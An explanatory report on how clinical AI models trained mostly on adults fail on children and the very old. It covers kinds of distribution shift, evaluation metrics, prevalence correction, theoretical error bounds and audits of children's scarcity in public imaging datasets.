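# Clinical AI across patient age groups: distribution shift and graceful failure

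## Why a patient's age matters to a clinical model

Clinical AI models take in data about a patient, such as an X-ray image, a heart rate or a health record, and return a finding or a risk. Developers build them from the data of past patients, most of them adults. The US hospital Cincinnati Children's reported in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) that children made up 6,026 of the 512,608 patients of known age in public collections of medical images. Hospitals treat people of every age, so an adult-trained model (one whose training data come wholly or almost wholly from adults) can be used to score a newborn. Researchers call the difference between the patients in a model's training data and the patients it later scores a distribution shift. They sort these shifts by what has changed: the inputs (covariate shift), how common the disease is (prevalence shift) or what a given input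 means (concept shift).

Software built for adult chest X-rays can mistake a child's normal anatomy for disease. In a case from South Korea, such software marked a consolidation (an area where fluid or pus has replaced the air in the lung, as in pneumonia) and a nodule on a four-month-old girl's unremarkable X-ray. It gave an abnormality score of 88%, far above the 15% needed to report a finding. It had marked her thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that is large in infants and shrinks with age. The case comes from *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022), which tested Lunit INSIGHT for Chest Radiography on 2,273 children's X-rays, although the product was intended for patients aged 19 and over. The paper also shows the X-ray of a 17-month-old boy with pneumonia, who scored 91%, so a doctor could not have told from the two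 scores alone which child was ill.

### Training, testing and the operating point

The developers of that product trained it on 262,445 frontal chest films of adults, 146,679 of them normal (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, 2025). During training, the program scores a film, and a training routine compares the score with a label from a radiologist or a written report. The routine then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next score is slightly closer to the label.

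Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained their own models to detect an enlarged heart. Each model had 89 million parameters. They trained it for at most 50 passes through the training films, in batches of 32 drawn equally from hearts with and without the condition, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

The model produces a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which it reports the disease. Erdman and colleagues chose it on another set of mostly adult films by maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. The last step is to test the model on held-out patients, whose data were not used in training, so that it cannot do well merely by memorising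 its examples. The Lunit product was tested this way on 1,015 films from five institutions.

Training, cut-off and test all drew on adults. The test result may be perfectly sound, and it is still a result about adults.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Shin and colleagues' figures serve to illustrate the basic measures. Their radiologist found something wrong on 347 films, and the software correctly marked at least one abnormality on 233 of these, a sensitivity of 67%. Of the 1,926 films that the radiologist considered clear, the software left 1,755 unmarked, a specificity of 91%. (The radiologist could see the software's output while deciding, which probably tilts both numbers in its favour.)

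Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high. For nodules, the software's sensitivity was 93.8% and its specificity 96.6%, but only 16 of the 2,273 films had a nodule, so the PPV was 16.5%. That implies 15 correct alarms and about 76 false ones. The same arithmetic may explain a result in *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection*, which compared two fracture detectors in 195 children and 803 adults. Neither tool's sensitivity or specificity differed significantly between the age groups, but one tool's PPV was significantly lower in children.

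AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 for the Lunit product at ages 2–6 and 0.96 at ages 7–14. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can be high even when the cut-off is badly placed. The best cut-off for these children was 44.5, compared with 15 for adults. Using the higher cut-off raised specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. Agarwal and colleagues chose the new cut-off using the same films they tested it on, so the gain would likely be somewhat smaller in a new group of children.

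For models that outline organs, the Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. TotalSegmentator, which outlines organs on CT scans, averaged 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children, according to a review by Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a hundred infants a 20% risk of sepsis, about twenty of them should turn out to have it. People can easily assume that a percentage on a screen is calibrated. The 88% on the Korean girl's film is a probability of disease only if about 88 of every 100 infants with that score are ill, and we can't tell whether they are from one healthy infant.

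Silent performance loss is a fall in accuracy that produces no error message and that users do not notice. Suppose a hospital opens a children's ward and sends the children's films to the software built for adults. False alarms rise, but the software shows no error, and the staff attribute the extra alarms to sicker patients. Graceful failure means that a system that may be wrong withholds or limits its output and passes the case to a safe alternative. Software that checked the girl's age in the image file could have withheld its score and sent her film straight to a radiologist.

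### What changes with age

Body proportions change with age. Radiologists judge heart size on an X-ray by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. A normal ratio is below 50% in adults and below 60% in newborns. Shin and colleagues describe a three-month-old boy with a ratio of 50%, which was normal for him, but the software reported an enlarged heart with a score of 56%. Laborie and colleagues also describe the infant chest as having triangular lungs, a high diaphragm and a heart that fills more of the image, all of which cause errors in programs built on adult anatomy.

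The thymus is a harder problem because its normal appearance varies so much. Çolak and Özkan (2022), in *Multidetector Computed Tomographic Evaluation of the Normal Characteristics of the Thymus*, measured it on the CT scans of 464 children. Its average width was 34 mm in the first year, 36 mm at ages 1–3 and 19 mm at 15–18, and its shape changed with age from mostly round or oval to mostly triangular. According to *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions*, it is visible on an ordinary X-ray within a day of birth but rarely after the age of eight.

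Human readers use a different rule for young children. *Intrathoracic tuberculous lymphadenopathy in children*, a guide to reading chest films for tuberculosis, advises against using the width of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) as a sign of swollen lymph nodes in this group. It points out instead that a normal thymus is soft and does not push other structures aside. A developer could not get the same effect by having software ignore that region in infants, because a widened mediastinum can also be a sign of disease. In *Anterior Mediastinal Mature Teratoma Presenting With Mediastinal Mass Syndrome*, doctors mistook a four-month-old's widened mediastinum for a large thymus. It was a tumour, and by six months of age the baby was struggling to breathe.

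In X-rays of children's limbs, growth plates can be mistaken for fractures. These are strips of cartilage near the ends of the bones, where the bones lengthen. Cartilage barely shows on X-ray, so a growth plate appears as a dark line across the bone, much like a fracture. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, tested a fracture detector on 1,672 sets of X-rays from patients aged 2 to 17. Growth plates accounted for more than half of its false alarms, even though the product's label explicitly includes children. The software marked 90% of its false alarms as low-confidence. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* shows an error without such a warning, in which a model marked open growth plates as a broken hip with confidence above 0.73. That model made only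 five false alarms in its external test, so the example is little evidence of how often this happens.

Models that work from numbers face the same difficulty. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* (Sepanski, Godambe and Zaritsky, 2018) charted children's heart rates from 1.2 million US emergency visits. The median was 153 beats a minute in the first month of life and 84 at age 17. A rate of 150 is ordinary in a newborn but faster than in 99% of 17-year-olds. These were emergency patients whom the hospital sent home, so the rates run higher than they would in healthy children at rest. The choice of limits also affects how many children are classed as "fast". In *Heart rate and respiratory rate in predicting risk of serious bacterial infection*, a study of feverish children, the limits from a standard emergency-care course put 30% in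 that group after their temperature had come down, while centile charts that adjust for age and temperature put 13% there.

Some blood test results also change with age. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of reference intervals for 41 serum biochemical analytes*, examined 2,627 samples from healthy children at one hospital in Shenzhen and found that 21 of the 41 tests changed with age. Sodium, potassium and glucose stayed fairly steady. Creatinine, a muscle waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, had a median of 23 µmol/L in children under two and about 58 at ages 12–17. The upper limit of normal under two was about 35. A one-year-old with a creatinine of 55 may therefore have failing kidneys, but a model that uses only adult values would treat that result as normal and miss the illness, the reverse of the error in the thymus case.

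Children's diseases and injuries differ from those of adults. *Artificial intelligence for radiological paediatric fracture assessment* notes that children's softer bones buckle and bow as well as snap. Shin and colleagues assessed eight findings, but their 2,273 films included only three cases of lung fibrosis and none of free air in the abdomen. Conversely, a child may have a condition that the software has no label for. Agarwal and colleagues show a four-year-old with a malformation of the veins and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The Lunit product marked the right spot but labelled it fluid and consolidation, because nothing on its list of ten findings was closer.

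Imaging conditions also differ for children. Çolak and Özkan's hospital set the strength of the CT beam by the child's weight. Laborie and colleagues point out that young children breathe and move during a scan, which blurs the image and leaves the lungs partly deflated. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that blood vessels, which are more visible in children lying on their backs, were sometimes mistaken for fluid in the lungs.

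Old age brings different changes. An 85-year-old may have heart failure, chronic lung disease and old rib fractures on one film, with a pacemaker hiding part of the lung. Frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes a minor illness dangerous, changes how test results should be read. A frail person has little muscle and therefore makes little creatinine, so a normal reading can hide poor kidney function. Common heart drugs hold the pulse down during an infection. "Adult" data may or may not cover such patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that patients of 40 to 65 dominate two large public collections of chest films, while most patients in another, PadChest, are over 65. Selection rules can remove more of the difficult cases. One pneumonia study in Laborie and colleagues' review excluded films with two or more devices, such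 as tubes or pacemakers, over the lungs. The films were of children, but the same rule on a geriatric ward would exclude many of the patients one would most want to test.

### Why "child" is too coarse

After excluding heart size, Shin and colleagues found that children aged two and under accounted for 81.5% of the incorrect results. An average over all children would hide this. Laborie and colleagues report a starker example from Candemir and colleagues, who applied an adult model for outlining lungs to three age groups. The Dice score was 0.37 under age two, 0.83 from two to ten, and 0.94 from eleven to seventeen, compared with 0.95 in adults.

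Studies divide childhood in quite different ways. The table includes work by Kumar and colleagues, who tested organ outlines on CT. Laborie and colleagues also reviewed this work.

| Study | Subject | Age bands |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Chest X-ray software | 2–6, 7–14 years |
| Candemir and colleagues | Lung outlines | Under 2, 2–10, 11–17 years |
| Kumar and colleagues | Organ outlines | 0–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–9, 10–16 years |
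| Çolak and Özkan | Thymus | 0–12 months; 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, 11–14, 15–18 years |
| Liu and colleagues | Blood tests | 28 days to 5 months, 6–11 months; 1–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–11, 12–17 years |
| Sepanski and colleagues | Heart and breathing rates | Every month to age 2, then every year to 17 |

Some of these divisions are based on biology and others on convenience. Agarwal and colleagues split their patients at age seven partly because it gave two groups of similar size. Liu and colleagues started with stages of growth, then merged or split them for each test, which gave boundaries at two, four and twelve years for creatinine. Adjusting the boundaries for each test seems better, since different quantities change at different ages. *A pipeline for the fully automated estimation of continuous reference intervals* found that alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme from liver and bone), haemoglobin and creatinine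 change most steeply in the first year and at puberty.

Studies tend to leave out the youngest patients. Agarwal and colleagues excluded children under two because their anatomy and illnesses differ so much, Ziegner and colleagues also started at two, and Liu and colleagues started at 28 days. One collection of children's data also can't substitute for another. *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models* (2024) compared three sets of children's chest films, one mainly of under-twos and another spread over ages 0–12, and found large gaps between most of the sets and between children's and adult films. The hospitals and equipment also differed, so age alone doesn't explain the gaps.

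### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which errors an age difference makes possible, but not how often they occur. An audit of training data or device labels shows which age groups are missing. That is only a reason to suspect a problem, since a model may still work on age groups absent from its training data.

Most of the direct evidence comes from retrospective tests like Shin and colleagues', in which researchers run a finished model on old records and compare its output with an expert's. All 20 studies in Laborie and colleagues' review were retrospective. These tests show that accuracy falls, but they are weak evidence that age is the cause, because most models lose some accuracy at any new hospital. They also cannot show harm, because nobody acted on the output. Controlled experiments provide better evidence about the cause. Erdman and colleagues trained heart-size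 models on several adult collections and ran each on healthy children from one Vietnamese hospital. False alarms rose steadily as the children got younger, whichever collection the model was trained on, and a quirk of that hospital could not easily produce this pattern. Because the test included only healthy children, it could not measure how often the models miss disease.

Benchmarks of out-of-distribution detectors (methods that flag cases unlike the training data) measure whether a warning is possible, and their results depend heavily on which unfamiliar cases the designers include. Monitoring studies measure whether a hospital would notice a decline, and how soon. Learning how clinicians respond to a wrong answer requires observing them. Ziegner and colleagues had three junior doctors read films before and after seeing the fracture detector's output, which led them to correct a wrong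 diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandon a right one in 1.5%. The doctors were reading old films with no time limit, conditions quite different from a busy night in an emergency department. Observing systems in routine use gives more realistic conditions but no control over everything else that varies. Experiments with fail-safe designs have to count the cases a system withholds as well as its errors, because software that refused every infant's film would make no errors on infants but would be useless for them.

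## How an age difference becomes a wrong prediction, in theory

A clinical model links an input x, such as a chest film or a heart rate, to an outcome y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the chance of meeting each combination of the two in a group of patients, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y) is how common the disease is. The chance of disease in a patient with a given input is p(y|x), and p(x|y) is how often each input occurs among ill or healthy patients. A risk model learns an estimate of p(y|x) from its training patients. It goes wrong in a new age group if p(y|x) is different there, or if its estimate was already poor for that group's inputs.

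### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. A child's forearm bones are smaller than an adult's, but a clean break through one is a fracture at any age. In prevalence shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Lung nodules were rare on the children's films that Shin and colleagues tested, which would be pure prevalence shift if films with and without nodules looked the same in children as in adults. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes because the correct label for the same input is different. A heart that takes up 55% of the width of the chest is normal in a newborn and enlarged in an adult.

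Under covariate shift, a model that had learned p(y|x) exactly would be as right about children as about adults. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add the condition that the training data must cover the range of inputs found in the new group. Nothing guarantees how a model will behave outside that range. Even within it, a model too simple to capture p(y|x) everywhere will fit best where the training data included the most patients. Developers can partly offset this by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new group.

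Prevalence shift also changes p(y|x), because p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x) by Bayes' rule. A shadow on a chest X-ray is less likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. But p(x|y) stays the same, since ill patients and healthy patients each look as they did before, and this makes prevalence shift much easier to repair than concept shift.

Published definitions of these shifts vary. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) counts any change in p(x) as covariate shift, whether or not p(y|x) stays the same. Castro and colleagues divide what this report calls concept shift into annotation shift, where experts label the same image differently, and manifestation shift, where the disease appears differently in the body. Most age differences are manifestation shift. Castro and colleagues warn that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about what the differences are.

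An age difference between patient groups rarely involves only one kind of distribution shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a program that outlines brain tumours, built on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients and then used in ordinary clinics with weaker scanners. The new patients have a different spread of ages, so the size and appearance of the brain and the mix of tumour types change. The weaker scanners also lower the image quality.

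### What a change in prevalence does

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients from each of two groups. The disease affects 20% of one group and 2% of the other.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

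The two groups produce nearly the same number of false alarms, but the group with fewer ill patients produces far fewer correct ones, so its positive predictive value is much lower. Staff who trusted the alarms in one group will find that more than five in six are false in the other. The AUROC is identical in both groups because it does not depend on how many patients are ill.

The model's percentages are now wrong too. A formula for correcting them appears in Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, where the researchers describe it as already well known. It multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by the ratio of that outcome's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a score s, an old prevalence π and a new prevalence π′:

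corrected score = (π′/π) s / [ (π′/π) s + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) (1 − s) ]

Suppose a model trained at 20% prevalence gives a score of 0.50 to a patient from a group with 2% prevalence. The disease term is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 and the no-disease term is 1.225 × 0.50 = 0.6125, so the corrected score is 0.05 / 0.6625, or about 0.08. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.42. A doctor who wants to act only when disease is more likely than not would need a raw score of about 0.92.

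The formula multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same number, here about 0.08. The patients therefore stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

The new prevalence is often unknown, so Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating it from the scores. Their procedure starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate of prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tried it on three small medical datasets, training on equal numbers of each class and testing at a prevalence of 20%. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. When the prevalence had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy slightly (from 87.0% to 86.9% on artificial data), so they advise testing for a change first.

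The procedure assumes that the original scores are reasonably well calibrated, that the new group is large enough to estimate a prevalence from, and that p(x|y) is the same in both groups. An age difference is quite likely to break the last assumption, and the correction can then make the predictions worse. Suppose a heart-size model gives healthy newborns high scores because their hearts fill more of the chest, and the average score on a ward is 0.45 when perhaps 2% of the babies are ill. The procedure takes 45% as its next estimate of prevalence and raises every score. Looking up the true prevalence would avoid that error, but the model would still mistake normal anatomy for disease.

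Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, make the same point about remedies in general, that a correction for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a change in the images. They add that the two causes can change a model's scores in similar ways. Their method for telling them apart needs no labels from the new group. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the old data to match it, and checks whether the images in the two sets still differ. If they don't, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they do, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the model's scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well. The method can identify prevalence shift, covariate shift or both, but not concept shift. (The paper's formal definition has prevalence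 shift leaving p(y|x) unchanged, which looks like a slip for p(x|y).)

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

The heart-to-chest ratio shows how hard that omission is to avoid. GPnotebook's *Cardiothoracic ratio*, a reference page for clinicians, sets the upper limit for newborns at 66% rather than 60%, but 55% is normal by either standard.

Two hypothetical maternity wards have babies with exactly the same spread of ratios. On the first ward, as in reality, the babies at 55% are healthy. On the second, newborn hearts follow the adult rule, so the babies at 55% are ill. An adult-trained model that flags everything above 50% is wrong about those babies on the first ward and right about them on the second. A test that examines only the inputs can't tell the wards apart, because it gets the same data from both. Telling them apart requires finding out which babies are actually ill,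 for instance with an ultrasound scan of the heart.

A ratio of 55% wouldn't look unusual either, because the training data contain plenty of adults with that ratio. Most of them are labeled "enlarged heart", so the model would likely predict that label with high confidence.

A chest film contains much more than a ratio. A newborn's film shows a large thymus and tiny ribs, so an OOD detector may well flag it as unlike the adult films. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's prediction is wrong. The prediction could still be correct, as it would be for a clean fracture. And if a model receives only a few numbers and no age, its input may contain nothing unusual to detect.

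The ratio is a crude measure even in adults. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* compared it with heart size on MRI and found that no single cut-off was accurate. It also explains that the heart looks larger on films of patients lying down. Infants usually lie down for a chest film, so their position may account for part of a newborn's high ratio. The cause doesn't affect the argument, because the model receives a ratio of 55% either way.

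Ultrasound measurements of the heart provide another example. *Normal Echocardiographic Reference Values* reports the ratio of the right ventricle's width to the left's in 769 healthy newborns, children and adolescents. The median was 0.83 in newborns. At age 17, the median was 0.53 and the highest value was 0.74. A typical newborn's ratio would thus be above the healthy range for a 17-year-old, in whom it could suggest a strained right heart. Most of the change happens in the first year (the median was already 0.55 at 12 to 24 months), so a single rule for all children would still be wrong for newborns.

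### A limit on the error in a new group

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in a group other than the one that supplied its training data. For a model trained on adults and used on newborns, it has this form:

error on newborns ≤ error on adults + ½D + sampling term + λ

The error on adults is what the developer measures in ordinary testing.

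D measures how far apart the two groups' inputs are for this type of model. Any two models the developer could have ended up with will disagree at some rate on adults and at some rate on newborns. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs of models. Measuring it requires no labels. A distance of this kind can be estimated by training a classifier to tell adult inputs from newborn ones. The distance is 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's error rates in the two groups). If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is 0. If it mislabels 1% of each group, the distance is 1.96, and half of that is already 0.98.

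The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating D from a limited number of patients. It equals 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m], where m is the number of patients from each group, v measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 patients from each group, a δ of 5% and a v of 10, which is far lower than for modern neural networks, the term is about 0.57.

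Finally, λ is the lowest total error, on adults plus newborns, that any single model of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no model of that type predicts well for both groups.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the only input is the heart-to-chest ratio and the developer must choose between flagging hearts above 50% and flagging hearts above 60%. Between the two limits are 10% of adults, all with enlarged hearts, and 30% of newborns, all healthy. Both rules are right about everyone else. The developer tests on adults and picks the 50% rule, which makes no errors on them. The rules disagree on 10% of adults and 30% of newborns, so half of D is 0.20. The 60% rule is the best for both groups together. It is wrong about 10% of adults and no newborns, so λ is 0.10. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound is 0 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is exactly the share of newborns that the chosen rule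 gets wrong.

If the newborns between the limits had been ill instead, the 50% rule would have made no errors and λ would have been zero, but D would have been the same. The change of meaning affects λ, which requires a diagnosis for each newborn, but not D, which a hospital can measure without labels.

For real images the bound is too loose to use as a forecast. A neural network can probably tell an adult's chest film from a newborn's almost every time, so half of D is close to 1 and the bound permits any error rate. The model may still work, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. In a simpler version of the bound, Ben-David and colleagues describe the difference in labelling between groups as one "which we expect to be small". That is reasonable for their example of spam filters, whose users largely agree on what spam is, but for heart size in newborns this difference is what causes the wrong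 prediction.

### Splitting a fall in performance into its causes

Once a hospital has some labelled cases from the new group, it can estimate how much each kind of shift contributed to a fall in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the model's errors on inputs both groups share. To find those inputs, the method trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and gives the most weight to cases the classifier cannot confidently assign to either group.

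Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of adults and 25% of children, and that on inputs both groups share it is wrong about 13% of adults and 20% of children. The 15-point difference in error has three parts. The first 3 points, from 10% to 13%, arise because children have more of the cases that were already hard in adults. The next 7 points, from 13% to 20%, arise on the same inputs, so they reflect a change in how those inputs relate to the correct answer. The last 5 points come from inputs that are rare or absent in adults.

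Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each part. For hard but familiar cases, the developer can retrain on the adult data and give those cases more weight. For a change in meaning, the developer may need new labelled data or an additional input that explains the difference. For unfamiliar inputs, the developer has to collect such cases and train on them. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite images, so it is an open question how well it works on patients of different ages.

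The method also works only where the groups overlap. Adults probably share many inputs with teenagers but very few with newborns. With almost no overlap, the method would attribute nearly all of the drop in performance to unfamiliar inputs, even if the real cause was a change in what the inputs mean. This may matter less in practice, because either explanation leads to collecting labelled data from newborns.

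Other methods give a finer breakdown. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) assigns each changed distribution a share of the fall in performance using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In effect, the method replaces the adult distributions with the children's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in performance from each replacement. Some shifts improve performance, so a small overall fall can hide a large harm that a large benefit nearly cancels. A small average fall can also hide a large fall in one subgroup. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore checks whether either broad kind of shift has produced such a subgroup, and only then searches for the variables responsible. This seems well suited to age, since many of the errors Shin and colleagues found were in children under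 about two.

### Why adding age as an input is not enough

Age is the obvious input to add. A model that receives the patient's age can in principle apply the newborn limit for heart size to newborns. The chance of disease given the ratio and the age may well be the same in every hospital, in which case adding age turns a concept shift into a covariate shift.

The shift from adults to newborns is a covariate shift with no overlap, since no adult in the training data has the age of a newborn. Training optimizes a model's accuracy only on the patients in that data. A model that applies a 50% limit at every age and one that switches to 60% in newborns do equally well on adults, so the training data provide no basis for choosing the correct one.

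How the model handles a newborn's age then depends on how the developer built it. Suppose it fits a straight line for the upper limit of normal, and that in the training data this limit rises slightly with age, from 48% at 30 to 52% at 80. Extended back to birth, the line gives a limit of about 46%, so the model would raise more false alarms in newborns than one that ignored age. A model made of decision trees can divide ages only at points within its training range, so it treats a newborn like the youngest adults in its training data. If the developer codes age in bands, the "under two" band has no training data, so its coefficient stays at an arbitrary starting value or shrinks to zero.

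Including age as an input can help if the training data include enough children of the relevant ages. A developer can also use knowledge from outside the training data, for example by replacing a heart rate with its distance from the median for the patient's age. This assumes that a given distance from the median means the same thing at every age, which would need checking.

### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

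A model can fail on a new age group in ways that need different repairs. It may no longer rank ill children above healthy ones. It may keep the ranking but lose its calibration, so that only 8% of the children it gives a 50% risk are ill. Or its operating point may be wrong for the new group, even if the ranking is intact.

If only the cut-off is wrong, the hospital can move it, as Agarwal and colleagues did for children's chest films. If calibration is poor, the hospital needs a new conversion from scores to probabilities, either the prevalence formula (where its assumptions hold) or a curve fitted to local patients. Neither repair can fix a poor ranking, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher leaves the patients in the same order and the AUROC unchanged. If a model scores healthy babies with a large thymus above babies with pneumonia, it needs retraining on children or an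 input that separates the two groups. Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking, either. In a group where 2% of children have the disease, a model that gave every child a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the sick children from the healthy ones.

Pooling the ages makes it easy to mistake one problem for the other. In the made-up case above, the heart-to-chest ratio ranks adults perfectly and could rank newborns perfectly too, with a different limit for each. In a pooled group, however, a healthy newborn at 55% outranks an ill adult at 52%. The pooled AUROC falls, and the model appears to need retraining when separate cut-offs would be enough. Researchers therefore need to measure the AUROC within narrow age bands that each include ill and healthy children. Because Erdman and colleagues tested only healthy children, their heart-size experiment can't show whether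 the models could no longer rank ill children above healthy ones or merely had the wrong cut-off.

Even moving a cut-off takes a lot of data. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital needs the records of about 1,000 children to find 20 who are ill. If the model detects 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

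## Audits of training data, device labels and rules

A developer who needs the records of 1,000 children will not easily find them in public datasets. Erdman and colleagues audited public medical imaging datasets, and the version of their audit in *Nature Health* (April 2026) covers 203 of them. According to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a trade-press report on the audit, 135 of those datasets had usable ages. These 135 datasets included the 512,608 patients mentioned earlier, of whom 6,026 (1.2%) were children. Only five datasets consisted entirely of children.

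### Children in public image collections

According to the team's 2025 preprint, the researchers read 46 papers from a specialist conference, Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, to learn where developers get their images. Of these, 37 used public data and 39 did not report patients' ages. They then searched the same kinds of sources: large repositories, competitions, benchmark collections and the most-cited datasets. They kept datasets of X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and retinal photographs that anyone could download without the owner's approval. They looked for patients' ages in each dataset's files, then in the accompanying paper. If they found none, they looked for an explicit statement that all the patients were adults. They counted anyone aged 17 or under as a child.

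This method misses some children. Owners tend to guard children's data more closely, and the rule about approval removed most of the childhood cancer datasets in The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large repository. The audit also treats everyone over 17 as an adult, so it can't show whether the very old are missing too. It covers only images, so it doesn't measure how well health-record datasets represent children.

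The preprint covered 180 datasets and found 4,558 children among 489,743 patients, or 0.9%. The share in the published version is 1.2%, so the change in the headline figure from "less than 1%" to "less than 2%" exaggerates the difference. Cancer scans, which come mostly from adults, don't explain the shortage. When the researchers left out every dataset that included cancer patients, more than half of the total, the children's share in the preprint rose only to 1.1%.

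The shortage varies widely by image type. The table gives the number of adult images per child's image in the two versions, and the dataset that supplied most of the children's images in the preprint.

| Imaging type | Preprint, 2025 | *Nature Health*, 2026 | Largest source of children's images (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 6 | EchoNet-Peds, heart scans (100%) |
| X-ray | 47 | 128 | RSNA Pediatric Bone Age, hand films (70%) |
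| MRI | 295 | 298 | BONBID-HIE, newborns with brain injury (77%) |
| CT | 302 | 317 | LoDoPaB-CT, scans for testing image reconstruction (72%) |

Only the X-ray figure changed much. A single dataset could account for a change that large, since the preprint's ratio of 47 would have been about 157 without the hand films.

The last column may matter more to a developer than the ratios. All of the children's ultrasound images are of hearts, so they don't help someone building a model for children's kidneys, even though ultrasound looks like the best-supplied type. Most of the children's X-rays show hands. Erdman and colleagues found almost 19,000 public images for models that diagnose disease from MRI, of which five came from children. Mixed collections don't fill the gap for the youngest either. The children in PadChest and in the US National Institutes of Health's chest X-ray collection are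 mostly older, and almost none are infants.

Children's lower use of imaging seems to explain only part of their shortage in the 135 datasets. Children are about 22% of the US population, but they have fewer scans than adults do. Erdman and colleagues cite a study of seven US health systems in which children accounted for 4% of imaging examinations in 2016. At that rate, the datasets would contain about 20,500 children instead of 6,026. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of examinations to a count of patients, and one year of US data to a worldwide collection.

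A developer needs enough children of each age, with and without the disease, regardless of how many adults are in the dataset. The 4% figure would be a poor target because a dataset could reach it with teenagers alone, and Erdman and colleagues don't treat it as one. A shortage of children also doesn't prove that a model fails on them. Two of the 20 studies in Laborie and colleagues' review found no drop in performance, and Erdman and colleagues needed their heart-size experiment to show an actual failure.

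### Missing ages and repackaged data

A third of the 203 datasets had no usable ages. (Cincinnati Children's reports this as a third of the images, but AuntMinnie's count of 135 usable datasets fits a third of the datasets.) The problem is worse among the most-cited datasets. Erdman and colleagues had to leave 63% of them out of the preprint's count.

The datasets without ages could contain many more children. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) tried to check this for 1.1 million skin images by using a group of models to estimate the missing details. Children made up 2.8% of the images with a recorded age and 3.0% of the whole collection once the estimates were included. The paper concludes that the images without ages do not contain a disproportionate number of children. That seems too strong to me as a general rule for medical data, because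 models trained on the recorded ages would tend to reproduce the same pattern whether or not it held for the images without ages.

Patients' ages are sometimes lost after a dataset is released. Developers often build new datasets from older public ones, which Erdman and colleagues call repackaging. In the preprint, 16 of the 180 datasets contained repackaged data. Eight of those 16 drew on sources that gave patients' ages, and all eight left the ages out. *Copycats* (2024) describes copies of medical image collections on the data-sharing sites Kaggle and Hugging Face that have duplicated images and missing patient details.

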